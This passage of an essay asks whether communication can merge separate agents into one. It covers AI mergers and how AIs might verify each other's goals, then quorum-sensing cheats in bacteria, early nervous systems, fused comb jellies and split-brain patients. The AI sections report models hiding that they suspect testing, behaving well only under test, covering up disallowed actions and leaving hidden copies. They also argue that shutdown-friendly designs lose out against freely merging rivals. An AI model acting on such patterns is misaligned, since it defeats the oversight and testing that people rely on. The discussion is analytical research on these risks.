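The terms of a merger have to reflect each side's strength. An AI with a 70% chance of winning expects 0.56 from a fight and would refuse an equal merger. Its rival expects only 0.24, so both would gain if the stronger AI received any share between 0.56 and 0.76. But if both AIs believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 0.56, and their demands will add up to more than the total. They could show each other the reasons for their confidence, but an AI with a secret plan might lose its advantage by revealing the plan.

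Averaging goals can also make an AI unwilling to merge. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, observes that two rational AIs may refuse to merge into another rational AI but agree to merge into one that is irrational by the usual standards. Suppose that one AI wants libraries, the other wants gardens, and the successor gives equal weight to both. If the resources could produce 1.1 units of libraries or 1 unit of gardens, the successor scores 0.55 by building only libraries and 0.525 by dividing the resources equally, so it will build only libraries. The AI that wants gardens would get nothing from the merger, so it would rather fight for 0.4 units.

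Both AIs would gain from letting a fair coin decide, since each would have an even chance of getting everything. But a successor that maximised the weighted average would have no reason to toss the coin, because it would score 0.55 by choosing libraries and only 0.525 on average by tossing. Changing the weights could at best make it indifferent. The AIs could instead give up control first, toss the coin, and then build a successor with the winner's goal. The problem also shrinks if each extra library is worth less than the one before, because a successor would then have a reason to build some of each.

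In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues against Hanson's preference for legal arrangements, on the grounds that AIs that could merge would have no reason to keep the peace through laws. Dai also notes that an AI designed to let people shut it down or change it might be unable to merge with an AI that does not allow this. Such safety measures could then put an AI at a disadvantage against rivals that merge freely.

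### Checking goals that lie in weights

In Tennenholtz's game, each program's text shows exactly what it will do. But a language model has billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can read its goals from them. Some advocates of merging reply that AIs would only have to isolate the parts of their networks that represent goals, and that AIs with separable goals might outcompete others because they could merge. Their reply assumes that such parts exist, which Hanson doubts.

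Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks produce their outputs, have become less ambitious about understanding them fully. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms in full. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular problems.

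Partial readings can still be useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. They used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which it believed it was being tested but did not say so. A partner in a merger would want to know hidden facts of this kind. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. The method also interprets the activations produced by particular inputs, so an inspector would still have to find the inputs that mattered.

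Observing a model's behaviour is not enough either. If a model would betray its partner in one of every 10,000 situations, 1,000 random tests would miss this about 90% of the time, and a model that recognised tests could behave well in all of them. Written reasoning may also become less informative, because Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

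The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is working on a method that it hopes could estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically, even if failures are rare and none has been observed. The estimate would be based on the structure the model acquires in training (Winer, 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*). If this worked, AIs might use a similar method to estimate the risk of betrayal. The method is still a research plan, and several parts of it do not yet exist.

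Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic way for a company to commit to a particular model and then prove that the model produced each response. This could stop an AI from presenting one model for inspection and using another afterwards. Two copies might also use such proofs to show that they have the same weights, much as Tennenholtz's programs compare their texts. The proof would establish which model was running, but not its goals or the instructions in its context.

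Building a successor jointly may not avoid the problem, even if both AIs can watch its training from the start. Today's developers control their models' training and still find behaviour they did not want, including attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Each AI would also need to know that the other had handed over everything. Copying makes this harder, since an AI could join the merger and leave a hidden copy of itself on another computer.

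Shulman proposes joint inspection to solve the same problem between superorganisms. Teams with members from each side would search for violations of an agreement, working inside an open-source program that prevented tampering. Their messages would be short and public to rule out secret codes, and any member could warn the outside world. Regularly returning the inspectors to a saved state would stop them from carrying secrets home. This could work without anyone reading a mind completely, but each side would have to admit inspectors wherever a hidden copy might run.

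Future AIs may be much better than people at reading weights, but the models they inspect would also be more capable and might be better at hiding their goals. It is hard to predict which ability will improve faster. For now, the argument that agents with different interests can cooperate by inspecting each other's code is good for programs with simple, readable rules but much less convincing for neural networks built by rivals.

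### Points on which the answer turns

If signals alone can restrain cheats, AIs with different goals might need only a good connection to start merging. Otherwise, they would need some other way to align their interests or check each other's behaviour. Bacteria are a useful test because they coordinate through chemical signals that some cells exploit.

We also need to know whether new channels of communication usually come before unity or after it. If they come before, fast connections between AIs would be an early sign of merging. If they come after, as many biologists would expect, fast connections may only improve teams that already have common goals. The origin of nervous systems gives evidence about which comes first.

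Hinton and Patel both treat bandwidth as a major advantage of AI, but agents may not need much of it to merge into one. Insect colonies can act as units with fairly simple signals, while human societies remain collections of individuals even though they have language. If so, the difference between 100 bits and a trillion would matter more for how quickly a merged system could learn than for whether it would merge.

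The kind of information that AI systems exchange matters as well as the amount. Averaging weight changes can transfer skills between models, and sharing activations can transfer what a model has computed about its current task. Neither necessarily makes the receiver adopt the sender's goals, and the receiver may not be able to use everything it gets.

Finally, Shulman's and Patel's arguments both depend on copies continuing to want the same things. Instances with identical weights may still pursue different aims after receiving different instructions and having different experiences, and they will then face many of the same conflicts as other agents. If their goals stay the same, they will have no conflicting interests to resolve through communication.

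## Whether chemical signals hold bacteria together when some cells cheat

Bacteria multiply so fast that cheats can evolve in a flask within two weeks, which lets researchers see whether signals restrain them. Many species coordinate by quorum sensing, in which cells release a molecule and change their behaviour when its concentration passes a threshold.

### A light switch for a whole population

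*Vibrio fischeri* is a marine bacterium that glows inside the light organs of certain squid. In each cell, the enzyme LuxI makes a small signal molecule that can pass from one cell to another. The molecule drifts away when cells are sparse, but when they are crowded it builds up and attaches to LuxR, a receptor protein inside the cells. LuxR then switches on the genes for producing light, about 20 other genes, and the gene for LuxI.

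Because of that last step, a cell that detects the signal starts making more of it. Suppose each dark cell adds 1 unit to the signal concentration, each glowing cell adds 10, and cells switch on at 100. A group of 99 cells stays dark. One more cell brings the concentration to 100, which switches the cells on and raises the concentration to 1,000. Without the feedback, the concentration would stay at 100, where small differences between cells would leave some glowing and others dark. At 1,000, even the least sensitive cells respond. The group also stays on until fewer than 10 cells are left, so brief losses of cells don't make it switch off and on.

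### Sensing neighbours or sensing surroundings

In 2002 the microbiologist Rosemary Redfield proposed that each cell in quorum sensing is detecting how quickly molecules drift away from it. The term "quorum" implies instead that the cells are counting each other. Enzymes that work outside the cell take a lot of resources to make, and they are wasted if they wash away. A cell can avoid this by first releasing a molecule that takes few resources to make and checking whether it stays nearby. *Collective sensing and collective responses in quorum-sensing bacteria* gives one of Redfield's main reasons: bacteria usually live at much lower densities outside the laboratory, so the concentration of the molecule around a cell may depend mostly on the cell's surroundings. If Redfield is right, the molecule did not evolve to influence other cells, so it is at most a cue for them.

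A cell that measures only one concentration cannot tell whether it is high because there are many cells or because the molecule is removed slowly. In the example above, 10 dark cells in a fluid that removes the molecule at a tenth of the usual rate would switch on just as 100 cells normally do. This is a problem for both theories in their pure form.

Experiments show that bacteria can respond to their own signals as well as their neighbours'. According to *Quorum Quenching Agents*, a single cell can switch on its response to the signal without neighbours if researchers confine it in a small enough space. But neighbours usually matter more in the cholera bacterium. *The intragenus and interspecies quorum-sensing autoinducers exert distinct control* compared a strain that makes and detects a signal with one that only detects it. When the two grew together, they responded almost identically,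 so the cells were reacting mainly to the shared supply and only slightly to their own output. Smith and Schuster describe a way for cells of another species, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, to sense their own signal, using proteins that adjust the cells' sensitivity to it.

Researchers have also varied cell density and signal separately in *P. aeruginosa*. *Microbial Primer* reports that an enzyme the cells release in response to the signal benefited them more at high density, as the original theory predicts. The benefit of products that stay inside the cell did not change with density.

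Other studies suggest that the signal carries more information than either theory allows. *Quorum sensing integrates environmental cues, cell density and cell history* found that, in the bacterium that causes pneumococcal pneumonia, the signal also reflects the environment and the cells' history. *Quorum sensing as a mechanism to harness the wisdom of the crowds* proposes that cells pool their estimates of the conditions around them, which would solve the kind of problem team theory describes. If 100 cells make independent errors of similar size, the typical error of their average is a tenth as large as that of a single cell.

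Biologists still disagree about what quorum sensing is for. *In silico bacteria evolve robust cooperation via complex quorum-sensing strategies* (Wang, Rattray and colleagues, 2020) reported considerable debate on the question, and *Quorum sensing as a mechanism to harness the wisdom of the crowds* (2023) still described its benefits to the cell as less well understood than its molecular machinery. The answer matters less for cheating, because cells do respond to molecules from their neighbours, and the enzymes they release feed those neighbours, whatever the molecules evolved to measure.

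### Potassium waves in biofilms

Bacteria can also signal electrically. *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, forms biofilms, which are dense communities held together by a slime the cells produce. In 2015 Jintao Liu and colleagues grew flat biofilms with a constant supply of food and saw their growth repeatedly stop and restart. *Social behaviours by Bacillus subtilis* reports that these cycles began once a biofilm was about 0.6 millimetres across and continued for more than a day.

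The pauses arise because the edge and the interior need each other. As *Extending the minimal model of metabolic oscillations in Bacillus subtilis biofilms* explains, cells at the edge get first access to incoming glutamate, their food, but lose their ammonia, which they need for nitrogen. Cells in the interior keep their ammonia but get only leftover glutamate. When the edge grows quickly, the interior starves and supplies less ammonia. The edge then has to slow its growth, which lets glutamate reach the interior again.

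Arthur Prindle and colleagues, in the same laboratory as Liu, found that bacteria signal the shortage to each other with potassium. A starving cell opens channels in its membrane and releases potassium. This changes the voltage of neighbouring cells and makes it harder for them to take in glutamate, so they run short and release potassium too. *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation* quotes Prindle and colleagues calling this a "bucket brigade". According to *Looking for keys in model organisms*, the team tracked the waves of voltage change with dyes, changed the food supply, and compared normal bacteria with ones in which they had suppressed the potassium channel.

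There is a good case for calling this integration, because the edge responds to a shortage deep inside the biofilm that no cell at the edge could detect by itself, and predicting what the edge will do next requires knowing the state of the interior. But the signalling depends on how sensitive the cells are. In the simulations of *An agent-based model of metabolic signaling oscillations in Bacillus subtilis biofilms*, cells released potassium when their glutamate fell below a threshold. Some ranges of thresholds produced steady waves, but one produced hardly any and another made the signalling collapse.

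*Physical communication pathways in bacteria* reports that the waves can also reach cells outside the biofilm that belong to a different species, *P. aeruginosa*, and are not otherwise part of the group. *B. subtilis* cells can leave a biofilm and reproduce elsewhere, so they have not gone through a transition in individuality.

These biofilms also grew from a single strain, so their cells were close relatives with little to gain from competing. A cell that took in glutamate as usual without releasing potassium might do well among them, but the experiments did not test this. Most tests of how cheats affect chemical signaling have used *P. aeruginosa*.

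### Cells that ignore the signal

*P. aeruginosa* infects people with burns, cystic fibrosis or weakened immune systems. When its signal passes the threshold, its cells release proteases, enzymes that break down protein outside the cell. Any cell nearby can absorb the digested food, even one that made no protease.

Steve Diggle and colleagues, in *Cooperation and conflict in quorum-sensing bacterial populations* (2007), studied two kinds of mutant that are common in nature. The signal-negative mutant responds to the signal but does not make it, and the signal-blind mutant does not respond to it. In a liquid with protein as the only food, both grew poorly by themselves. Adding the signal let the signal-negative mutant grow well, and adding protease did the same for the signal-blind mutant. In a rich liquid whose food needed no digesting, both mutants far outgrew the normal strain, so making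 the signal and responding to it must slow growth.

Diggle and colleagues then mixed each mutant with normal cells in the protein-only liquid. They had engineered the mutants to give off light, so they could track their growth. Discover's *cooperating bacteria are vulnerable to slackers* gives the results:

| Mutant | Share at the start | Share at the end | Growth in the ratio of mutants to normal cells |
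|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-blind | 1% | 45% | 81-fold |
| Signal-negative | 3% | 66% | 63-fold |

The signal-blind mutants took only two days to reach 45%. They increase because they spend no energy responding to the signal. The signal switches on at least 5% of the bacterium's genes, which probably takes far more energy than making the signal. If a million cells share the food that one cell's protease releases, that cell gets a millionth of the food but uses all the energy needed to make the protease.

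Cells can exploit the signal itself. Mund, Diggle and Harrison (2017), in *The Fitness of Pseudomonas aeruginosa Quorum Sensing Signal Cheats*, grew bacteria on food that the cells digest internally, using an enzyme they make only when the signal is present. The cells had no shared protease to exploit, but mutants that didn't make the signal still outcompeted normal cells by responding to the signal the normal cells had made.

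Cheats also arise by mutation. In 2007, Kelsi Sandoz and colleagues started cultures with only normal bacteria and grew them on protein. After 12 days, they isolated colonies that made very little protease, all with mutations in a gene needed for quorum sensing. Within 20 days, such cells made up 40% of the cultures. *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Microbial Community Interactions* describes similar laboratory systems in three other species.

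Signal-blind cells can also prosper for reasons other than cheating. Feng, Kostylev and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of cheater invasion in a cooperating population of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, sampled mixed cultures repeatedly. Signal-blind mutants rose from 1% to 24% in the first day by growing faster than normal cells. After about 60 hours their share began to rise again, mainly because the liquid had become alkaline and was killing normal cells faster than mutants. Signal-blind mutants are also common in infected patients, and Mould, Stevanovic and colleagues, in *Metabolic basis for the evolution of a common pathogenic Pseudomonas aeruginosa variant*, attribute this to differences in metabolism and not to how the strains affect one another.

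Cheats gain less as they spread, because fewer cells are left to exploit. In a flask, this can slow the cheats before they ruin the culture. Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster, in *Putting theory to the test*, removed that protection by using a chemostat, a vessel into which fresh food flows while old culture flows out. It replaced 12% of its volume each hour, so a population had to double about every six hours to avoid washing out. Normal cells alone kept up a high density, but adding signal-blind cheats made the populations collapse completely, even though the normal cells still had a working signal.

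### What keeps cheats in check

Diggle and colleagues found that cheats were much less successful when cells interacted mainly with close relatives, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Relatedness can protect cooperation even though cheats always grow faster than the cells around them.

Suppose one tube starts with 90 cooperators and 10 cheats, and another with 10 cooperators and 90 cheats. In the first tube, which has plenty of protease, cooperators multiply tenfold and cheats twelvefold. In the second, cooperators double and cheats multiply by 2.4. The cheats' share rises in each tube, but the two tubes together end with 920 cooperators and 336 cheats, so the cooperators' share of all cells rises from 50% to 73%. If the same cells had started evenly mixed and cheats had again multiplied 20% more, the cooperators' share would have fallen to about 45%.

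*Conflict of interest and signal interference* followed this over many generations. In populations where relatedness was lower, mutants spread that made less signal and responded less to it. The bacteria then did less harm to wax moths infected with them. There are signs of the same process outside the laboratory. *Microbial Primer* reports more variation in the genes for shared products that quorum sensing controls than in the genes for private ones. We would expect this if the shared products persist because they help relatives, since natural selection acts more weakly on benefits that partly go to others.

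Spatial structure can keep relatives together. A cell in a biofilm stays near its own descendants, and the slime limits how far its enzymes spread. In The Scientist's *Cooperation and Cheating*, Diggle calls this the easiest explanation for why cheats have not taken over. The article also describes an experiment in which a thick growth medium helped cells that released an iron-gathering molecule compete with cells that did not. But *Quorum-sensing and cheating in bacterial biofilms* found that signal-blind mutants gained at the expense of normal cells even in biofilms. Adding protease reduced the mutants' advantage, which suggests that they had been exploiting their neighbours' protease.

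The signal can also control benefits that a cell does not share. Dandekar, Chugani and Greenberg (2012), in *Bacterial quorum sensing and metabolic incentives to cooperate*, showed that this restrains cheats. They gave *P. aeruginosa* both protein and adenosine, a nutrient it digests with an enzyme that stays inside the cell. The same signal switches on that enzyme and the protease, so a cell that ignores the signal saves the energy of making protease but digests adenosine poorly. Mutants that ignore the signal did not emerge in 30 days.

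Critics suggested that the bacteria had adapted to live on adenosine, leaving cheaters nothing to exploit. Feng and colleagues tested this with a strain that had already adapted to adenosine. Its signal-blind mutants grew as well as normal cells when each grew alone on adenosine, but the mutants declined when the two grew together. This result counts against both the critics' explanation and the idea that the mutants were merely missing out on a private benefit. Feng and colleagues say they do not know how the normal cells held the mutants back.

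Schuster, Sexton and Hense (2017), in *Why Quorum Sensing Controls Private Goods*, accept that private benefits can stabilise cooperation but argue that this is a by-product, and that quorum sensing came to control them for other reasons. Either way, a cell could still cheat through a mutation that disabled only the protease gene. It would save the resources needed to make the protease and keep the enzyme for adenosine.

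Normal cells can also harm the cheats directly. When *P. aeruginosa* responds to the signal, it makes both cyanide and protection against it, so cells that cannot respond are more easily poisoned. *Collaboration between a temperate phage and Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing* (Chen, Traxler and colleagues, 2025) reports that cheats usually level off at about 25–40% of a culture. If the normal cells cannot make cyanide, cheats can reach 80–90%, and the population stops growing.

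The effect depends on conditions. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2018) found in *A Metabolic Trade-Off Modulates Policing of Social Cheaters* that cheats and cooperators reached a stable balance in liquid containing ammonium sulfate, but that without it the cheats took over and the population collapsed.

Chen and colleagues also found a strain that kept cheats below 10% without making any cyanide. It carried a virus in its DNA that killed signal-blind cells more readily than normal ones. They put the virus into a strain that could not make cyanide and started 11 cultures with 10% cheats. All 11 were still growing at the end of the experiment, whereas 11 similar cultures without the virus had stopped growing by the fifth day.

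### Whether the signal does any of the restraining

The signal alone can reduce the rewards of cheating. In *Quorum sensing protects bacterial co-operation from exploitation by cheats*, Allen, McNally and colleagues (2016) measured less signal and enzyme from each normal cell as the share of signal-blind cells increased. Signal-blind cells lack the feedback that increases signal production, so a group with many of them has a weaker signal. In the earlier example, 100 responding cells produce a concentration of 1,000. If half of them were signal-blind and made 1 unit each, the concentration would be 550. Normal cells then make less enzyme, so they waste less on cheats. Wang and colleagues found that simulated bacteria could also evolve robust cooperation through quorum sensing.

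Allen and colleagues show that this lets cooperation survive at lower relatedness than it otherwise could, but they do not show that relatedness stops mattering. The response also relies on cheats making little signal, because a cell that made plenty of signal but no enzyme could cause its neighbours to produce more enzyme.

*Collective sensing and collective responses in quorum-sensing bacteria* describes a model in which cells can use signals to manipulate others. When all the cells in a group are clones, evolution favours a weak, steady signal, termed a "conspiratorial whisper". As strains mix, cells at first evolve to signal more, even though they cooperate less. The model shows why more signalling need not mean more unity, although the evolution experiment in *Conflict of interest and signal interference* did not find cells manipulating others in this way.

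*Sharing the sandbox* concludes that quorum sensing does not seem sufficient to keep cheats out completely, and the collapsing cultures support this. Signals can help hold together cells whose interests differ by making cooperation depend on who else is responding and by controlling private benefits and poisons, which changes what a cheat can gain. But where cells mix freely and cheating still benefits the cheat, cells can ignore the signals others send.

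## Whether nervous systems united animal bodies or served bodies already united

Cheats are a smaller problem for an animal than for bacteria in a flask, because nearly all the cells in its body carry the same genes. Distance is a greater problem, because a molecule that one cell releases soon reaches the next cell but takes far too long to reach the other end of the body. Nerve cells, or neurons, overcome this by sending electrical pulses along thin fibres.

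The nervous system would be a strong example of communication creating a larger unit if animal cells became a single individual only once neurons connected them. But if the cells already formed one individual, neurons only made it faster and more capable.

### Diffusion and nerve conduction

Molecules in water spread by diffusion. Collisions push them in random directions, so they keep doubling back, and going twice as far takes four times as long. The typical time to move a distance x along a line is

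x² / 2D,

where D is the diffusion coefficient, a measure of how fast the molecule spreads. For a small signalling molecule, D is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second. Jékely (2021), in *The chemical brain hypothesis for the origin of nervous systems*, gives a similar value, 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, for the hormone oxytocin. The table compares diffusion with a nerve fibre that conducts at 1 metre per second.

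| Distance | Diffusion | Nerve fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 10 micrometres, about the width of a cell | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 milliseconds |
| 1 millimetre | 17 minutes | 1 millisecond |
| 1 centimetre | 28 hours | 10 milliseconds |
| 1 metre | 32 years | 1 second |

Large proteins spread even more slowly. Serum albumin, a blood protein, spreads about a tenth as fast as the molecule in the table and would take nearly 12 days to cross a centimetre.

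Cells can spread a signal faster by relaying it. If each cell that detects the molecule releases more of it, the molecule has to diffuse only from one cell to the next. At 0.1 seconds for every 10 micrometres, the signal crosses a millimetre in 10 seconds instead of 17 minutes, plus the time the cells take to react. A nerve fibre is still 10,000 times faster. Flowing blood can also carry molecules around a large body, although Jékely thinks circulation evolved after the first nervous systems. An animal a few centimetres long therefore needs something like neurons to move quickly as a whole, but a small or slow animal may not.

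### Bodies that manage without neurons

Multicellular life evolved several times, as Jablonka and Lamb note, and its most complex forms are plants, animals and fungi. Of these, only animals have neurons. Yet a leaf cell depends on its tree much as a liver cell depends on its body, so a transition in individuality does not require a nervous system.

Plants rarely have to move quickly, but the green alga *Volvox* swims, and it suggests that even a moving body can act as one without neurons. It forms a ball of a few thousand cells, most of them at the surface, where each one beats two whip-like flagella. In some species, these surface cells cannot reproduce, and only a few large cells inside the ball do. *Fidelity of adaptive phototaxis* (Drescher, Goldstein and Tuval, 2010) explains how one such species swims towards light. A surface cell beats its flagella less strongly when the light on it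 gets brighter, and then gradually recovers. The ball spins as it swims, so its cells keep turning into and out of the light. Those on the bright side push less than those on the dark side, which steers the ball towards the light. Each cell responds to the light without needing a message from another.

This works only if the cells recover at the right speed. If the ball spins too slowly, they recover while they are still on the bright side, and both sides then push about equally. When the researchers slowed the spin by making the water thicker, the colonies became much worse at steering, as the researchers' model had predicted. In terms of team theory, natural selection has given every cell a good rule that relies only on what the cell can detect itself.

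*Trichoplax*, a flat marine animal about a millimetre across, does use messages, although it has no neurons or muscles. It glides on beating hairs called cilia and stops when it finds algae to digest. Senatore, Reese and Smith (2017), in *Neuropeptidergic integration of behavior in Trichoplax adhaerens*, found that adding a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, stopped the cilia. Some of the animal's own cells contain a similar peptide, but they make up only about 4% of the cells on its lower surface. The researchers inferred that these cells relay the signal, with each cell's release prompting others nearby to release theirs.

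When one *Trichoplax* paused, its neighbours often paused too, even if they were not touching it. The same kind of chemical signal seems to coordinate the cells of one body and the behaviour of several animals, which remain separate.

Sponges have no neurons either, and nobody has yet found signalling peptides of this kind in them. But the ancestors of sponges and *Trichoplax* may have had neurons. Jékely, Paps and Nielsen (2015) explain in *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems* that this depends partly on when comb jellies, transparent sea animals with a nervous system, branched off. If they did so before all other living animals, either nervous systems evolved twice or sponges and placozoans (the group that includes *Trichoplax*) lost theirs. In the second case, sponges and placozoans would show only that a body can stay united without neurons. Plants,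 fungi and *Volvox* are better evidence that a body can become united without neurons, because their ancestors never had them.

Fossils do not settle whether united bodies or nervous systems came first. *Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems* (Budd, 2015) argues that animals evolved relatively late and that their nervous systems arose near the end of the Ediacaran period, which ended about 539 million years ago. The New York Times (2024) puts the split between comb jellies and other animals much earlier, at about 700 million years ago. These dates are too uncertain to establish how long animals lived without neurons.

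### What the first neurons did

Single cells could already detect stimuli, remember and choose between responses, as *Elementary nervous systems* points out, so neurons must have added something else. Biologists have no half-evolved neurons to study in living animals. *Deciphering the evolutionary route to the first neurons* (De Wiljes, Van Elburg and Keijzer, 2018) reports that even jellyfish and comb jellies have complete neurons, with electrical signals, long fibres and synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another cell.

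*An option space for early neural evolution* (Jékely, Keijzer and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) distinguishes two groups of theories. Input-output theories hold that neurons first linked the senses to action, so that a touch on one side of an animal could make the other side pull away. Internal coordination theories hold that neurons first organised the body's own activity. *Modeling spontaneous activity across an excitable epithelium* notes that input-output theories are more familiar and closer to how most people think of the human brain.

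Keijzer favours internal coordination. A muscle cell that contracts alone barely moves the body, and crawling or swimming requires whole sheets of cells to contract in a pattern. His "skin brain thesis" holds that early nervous systems evolved to organise these sheets (*Moving and sensing without input and output*, Keijzer, 2015). This ability brought a new kind of sensing, because bumps and hollows much larger than a cell affect how such an animal moves over a surface.

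If Keijzer is right, neurons united a sheet of contracting cells so that it could work as a single muscle, when it might otherwise have twitched in many places at once. This would have made the animal a more capable agent, but it would not have been a transition in individuality if the cells already depended on being part of a body to live and reproduce.

Jékely's chemical brain hypothesis starts earlier, with cells that coordinated by releasing peptides. A peptide affects only cells with a matching receptor, so a cell can signal to specific others without touching them. There are 20 common amino acids, so a chain of five can have 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different sequences, whereas nitric oxide, a gas that sponges use as a signal, has only one form. *Trichoplax* has more than ten signalling peptides, each in different cells.

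As bodies grew, diffusion became too slow. Jékely suggests that cells then grew long extensions, which let them release peptides over a larger area. Synapses may first have connected cells with the same peptide so that they released it together, and only later come to control muscles. Part of this idea dates from the 1950s, when, according to *Multiple Origins of Neurons From Secretory Cells*, Clark, Haldane and Grundfest proposed that neurons evolved from cells that secrete chemicals.

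Modern brains are consistent with this account. In the outer layer of a mouse's brain, almost every neuron makes signalling peptides or has receptors for them. However, animals could have evolved synapses first and added most of these peptides later.

Genetic evidence is more helpful. In *Stepwise emergence of the neuronal gene expression program in early animal evolution*, Najle and colleagues (2023) examined which genes were active in individual cells from four kinds of placozoan. They found 14 types of cell that release peptides and have active genes for parts of the sending side of a synapse. The cells that give rise to them resemble those that produce neurons in other animals. Sponges and comb jellies did not have the same pattern.

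Najle and colleagues infer that much of the machinery in our neurons evolved for chemical signalling before neurons like ours existed. Their results also make it more plausible that comb jellies evolved neurons separately. The results don't completely rule out a placozoan ancestor with neurons, since neurons that had lost their synapses might look similar to the cells placozoans have today.

These theories disagree about what neurons did first, but they all start with a body that has several kinds of cell. That order also fits Hamilton's rule. A neuron does not itself produce a new animal, and the rule favours such a sacrifice only if the cells that benefit carry the same genes. Nervous systems therefore probably evolved in bodies that were already individuals by the evolutionary standard, and then made those bodies much better at acting as one. Jablonka and Lamb could still be right to call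 the evolution of nervous systems a major transition in how animals handle information.

Chemical signals between cells, however, are older than neurons and may have helped the first animal bodies form, so we cannot conclude that communication in general began only after bodies had united.

### Comb jellies that fuse

Comb jellies allow a stronger test of Levin's argument than tadpoles do, because two that began life separately can fuse. At a marine laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, the biologist Kei Jokura noticed a comb jelly that was twice the size of the others and had two mouths because two injured animals had fused.

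Jokura, Anttonen and colleagues (2024) then cut tissue from pairs of the ctenophore *Mnemiopsis leidyi* and held the animals together overnight, as they report in *Rapid physiological integration of fused ctenophores*. Nine of the ten pairs fused, according to The New York Times. After only about two hours, the two animals began contracting in step, and when the researchers poked one, both flinched. Food that entered one animal's mouth also reached the other's gut.

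The television station KVIA reports that the fused animals still had two sensory organs and two sets of anal openings. Scientific American's *Comb Jelly with Two Butts Is Actually Two Individuals Fused Together* adds that the two halves defecated at different times. It also describes 1930s experiments in which the biologist B. R. Coonfield combined the bodies of four comb jellies with the mouth, sensory organs and anus of a fifth.

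The nervous systems may not have joined. The Marine Biological Laboratory's *Comb Jellies Uniquely Evolved to Sense Their World* calls this only a possibility, because the evidence comes from behaviour. *Regeneration in the ctenophore Mnemiopsis leidyi* found that wounds in this species close within about two hours, which is roughly how long the pairs took to synchronise. Once the tissue has joined, a contraction on one side might pull on the other and trigger a contraction there, even if no nerve signal crosses the join. Recordings from neurons on both sides could help show which explanation is right.

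Even so, two unrelated animals began to move as one within hours. This is good evidence for Levin's claim that a direct connection can turn separate agents into a larger one, at least for simple behaviour. But each half presumably keeps its own eggs and sperm, and its offspring would be ordinary comb jellies, so the pair is not a new individual in the evolutionary sense.

Most animals attack tissue from other members of their species, which is why transplant patients need drugs to suppress their immune systems. Jokura and colleagues suggest that comb jellies may lack this defence. The sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* shows why the defence can be useful. Neighbouring colonies sometimes fuse and share a blood supply. *Somatic and germ cell parasitism in a colonial ascidian* (Stoner and Weissman, 1996) found that cells from one colony can then take over the other's production of eggs and sperm.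 Colonies normally fuse only if they share a variant of a particular gene, which is much more likely if they are related.

### Severed hemispheres

Surgeons have done roughly the opposite to people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibres through which the brain's two hemispheres exchange much of their information. The cut can reduce seizures. The left hemisphere controls the right hand, receives what a person sees on the right, and usually controls speech. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives what the person sees on the left.

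In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga used this arrangement to show each hemisphere different things. When a picture appeared on the left, patients said they had seen nothing, but they could pick out the matching object with the left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient known as Joe, who saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand without knowing why.

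Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, describe another patient, JW, who saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. He drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. Both words affected the drawing, but he did not combine them into a meaning that neither word has alone.

In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged the usual conclusion that split-brain patients have two separate minds. They tested two people with a completely severed corpus callosum and confirmed that they could not compare things on opposite sides of their vision. But both patients knew when something had appeared anywhere in view, and they did much better than chance at reporting its location, orientation and identity, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. Neuroskeptic, in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?*, quotes the researchers'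 report that both patients felt in control of their whole body and noticed no second person in it. Pinto and colleagues conclude that severing the corpus callosum divides perception but leaves a single conscious mind.

A later experiment, *Visual integration across fixation*, supports part of this picture. It found that a split-brain patient no longer combined visual information from the two sides automatically, but could still do so deliberately.

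Volz and colleagues think two minds could produce Pinto's results by giving each other cues, such as tiny movements of the eyes or face. An earlier patient, LB, knowingly did something similar. When a digit from 2 to 9 appeared on his left, he counted silently until one number "stood out", then said it aloud. Larger digits took him longer. Identifying one of eight equally likely digits takes only 3 bits, so even a very slow channel could carry the answer.

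Volz and colleagues also cite a test in which patients searched for a target among other shapes. The patients were about twice as fast when half the shapes appeared on each side as when they all appeared on one side. People with intact brains were no faster with this arrangement, which suggests that the patients' hemispheres searched independently.

De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides of the dispute, agreed in their review that the evidence cannot yet show whether a split-brain patient has one mind or two. They suggest asking a patient to silently choose one of four options and using a brain scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere. If two independent minds each chose at random, their choices would match a quarter of the time.

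Outside the laboratory, the patients seem ordinary and say they feel unchanged, although nobody has observed their daily lives systematically. This is less surprising given that the two hemispheres still have shared interests. The operation removes much of the communication between them, but they keep the same body and memories of life before surgery, and neither can reproduce separately or gain by harming the other. By the evolutionary standard, the patient is still one organism, regardless of how many minds there are.

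### How much of the connection a brain needs

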